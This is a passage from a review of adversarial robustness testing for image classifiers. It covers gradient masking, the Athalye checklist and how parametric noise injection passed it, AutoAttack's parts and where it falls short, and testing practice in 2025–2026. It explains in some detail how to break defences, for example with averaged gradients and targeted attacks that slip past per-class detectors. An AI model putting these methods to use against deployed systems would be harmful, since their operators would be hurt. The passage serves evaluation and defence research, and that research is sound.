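Very large budgets are useful in testing because the tester can work out in advance how far accuracy should fall. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Yet a defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this budget. Tramèr and colleagues recognised this as a sign of masking. They removed some steps that made the gradients unreliable, then ran a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn with a budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell to 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

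Boytsov and colleagues found the same sign in their front-end networks, whose accuracy under attack did not reach zero even with a budget of 1, which is enough to replace any picture with any other. If accuracy does fall to chance as the budget grows, that shows only that the attack works at large budgets.

Gradient-free attacks avoid bad derivatives but can still fail because of the loss they use. For the logits 20, 0 and −2, a standard 32-bit program computes a cross-entropy of exactly 0 for the true class, and small changes to the picture leave it at 0. Comparing cross-entropy values therefore gives an attack no information about which changes help, so it needs to use the logits or a margin loss instead.

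These attacks also differ in strength. On one of Boytsov and colleagues' front-end networks, adding Square to AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%. That drop revealed the masking, but 41.0% was still a large overestimate of the network's robustness, since transferred adversarial examples lowered accuracy to 15.2%. Transfer works best when the tester has a similar network that doesn't mask its gradients. Without such a network, a failed transfer attack is only weak evidence that the defence works.

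A small advantage for a gradient-free attack also doesn't prove masking. On the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the gradient-free Square attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both APGD attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 90.57%. But Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with a tuned gradient attack and many more restarts, so the APGD runs may just have been too short.

### Why passing the checks is not enough

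Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients in 2018:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a counterexample, a defence called parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

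Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They then ran ten steps of PGD from five starting points, with a budget of 4 brightness levels. The table shows one version of the defence.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | PGD, one gradient per step | PGD, average of 25 gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
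| With noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Averaging the gradients showed that the noisy network was over 6 points less robust than the one without noise, although it had seemed almost 10 points more robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons that Popovic and colleagues made under PGD, across two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding noise. The noisy gradients were still good enough for iterated attacks to beat one-step attacks and for larger budgets to help, which may be why the defence passed the checklist. A targeted attack changes the label in the loss, which would not have removed the noise.

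Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checklist, though they note that this may not catch every case. Passing every check does not prove that an evaluation has succeeded, because each check is designed to detect a particular kind of failure.

### What AutoAttack covers and where it fails

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would not have to choose settings for each defence. It combines four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

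| Attack | Loss or method | Targeted? |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Loss for the true label | No |
| APGD with DLR | Scaled logit difference | Yes, nine classes |
| FAB | Smallest change that crosses a boundary | Yes, nine classes |
| Square | Random search, no gradients | No |

AutoAttack still includes the untargeted cross-entropy attack because it is widely used and worked best on randomised defences. On 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the designers of that defence had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

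The targeted APGD attack was the most reliable of the four. It was at most 12 points behind the best of the others on any network, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59. A tester who can run only one of these attacks should therefore usually choose targeted APGD.

AutoAttack's largest shortfall came on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can switch which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide. Targeted APGD left 32.34% accuracy, Square left 20.44% and all four attacks together left 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained network with this defence to 0.16% accuracy by following a smoothed gradient, estimated from 20,000 small changes to the input, for 100 steps.

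This was probably one of the two defences that Tramèr and colleagues say they broke completely but AutoAttack broke only partly. The two were among four defences they tested that Croce and Hein had also tested. AutoAttack also fails against the front ends of Boytsov and colleagues, particularly when the system picks one of several such networks at random. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, but it contains only gradient attacks, which fail if the gradients are masked. The standard version warns users about randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues describe the warning as easy to miss.

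AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to a system that rejects suspicious inputs, because an attack on such a system has to get past the detector as well as change the label. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one such system, which has a separate detector for each class and uses only the detector for the predicted class. Its designers had tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once, which made the attack harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class, raised the classifier's score and the detector's score for that class together, and repeated this for every wrong class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. Choosing a target determined which detector the attack had to fool, although the goal was still untargeted.

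Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They therefore want defence papers to focus on attacks designed for the specific defence being tested, and to treat standard attacks as a sanity check.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

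AutoAttack is now the usual robustness test for deterministic image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences and does not accept randomised ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default benchmark for defences. The full standard version uses both targeted and untargeted losses and counts the worst result for each image.

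Researchers who use only PGD often leave out the targeted loss. Durgule, for example, uses untargeted cross-entropy for all three restarts. The resulting error in robust accuracy is often modest, because loss saturation is unlikely in most adversarially trained networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy measured with untargeted cross-entropy alone was higher than with all of AutoAttack by 0.7 points on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 2.7 points on one with fast adversarial training and 8.7 points on one trained with MMA. Errors of this size can still change which of two competing defences ranks higher.

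Some recent papers still check for masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Their main white-box attack was APGD, but they also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack, to look for masked gradients, as Athalye and colleagues (2018) advised.

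AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, which encourages shortcuts. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, to run it on 1,000 pictures with one large network. They propose a measure that needs no attack. It computes one gradient per picture and checks whether the places where the network is sensitive match the picture's edges, on the hypothesis that they match more often in robust networks. Using settings chosen on other models, they took 103.8 seconds to rank five models that answer questions about pictures.

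The new measure ranked pairs of models in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time. It may also fail on saturated networks, because when the images have no labels, Wang and colleagues compute the cross-entropy for the class the network predicts, and the gradient of that loss vanishes when the network is very confident. They present the measure as a first stage that attacks or formal proofs can follow, and they do not treat PGD or AutoAttack as ground truth either.

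Talluri's April 2026 review introduces a testing package meant to save time in another way, by screening networks for masked gradients before running slow attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the package flagged really were masked. That figure doesn't measure how many masked networks it misses, which matters more to a tester deciding whether to skip the full attack.
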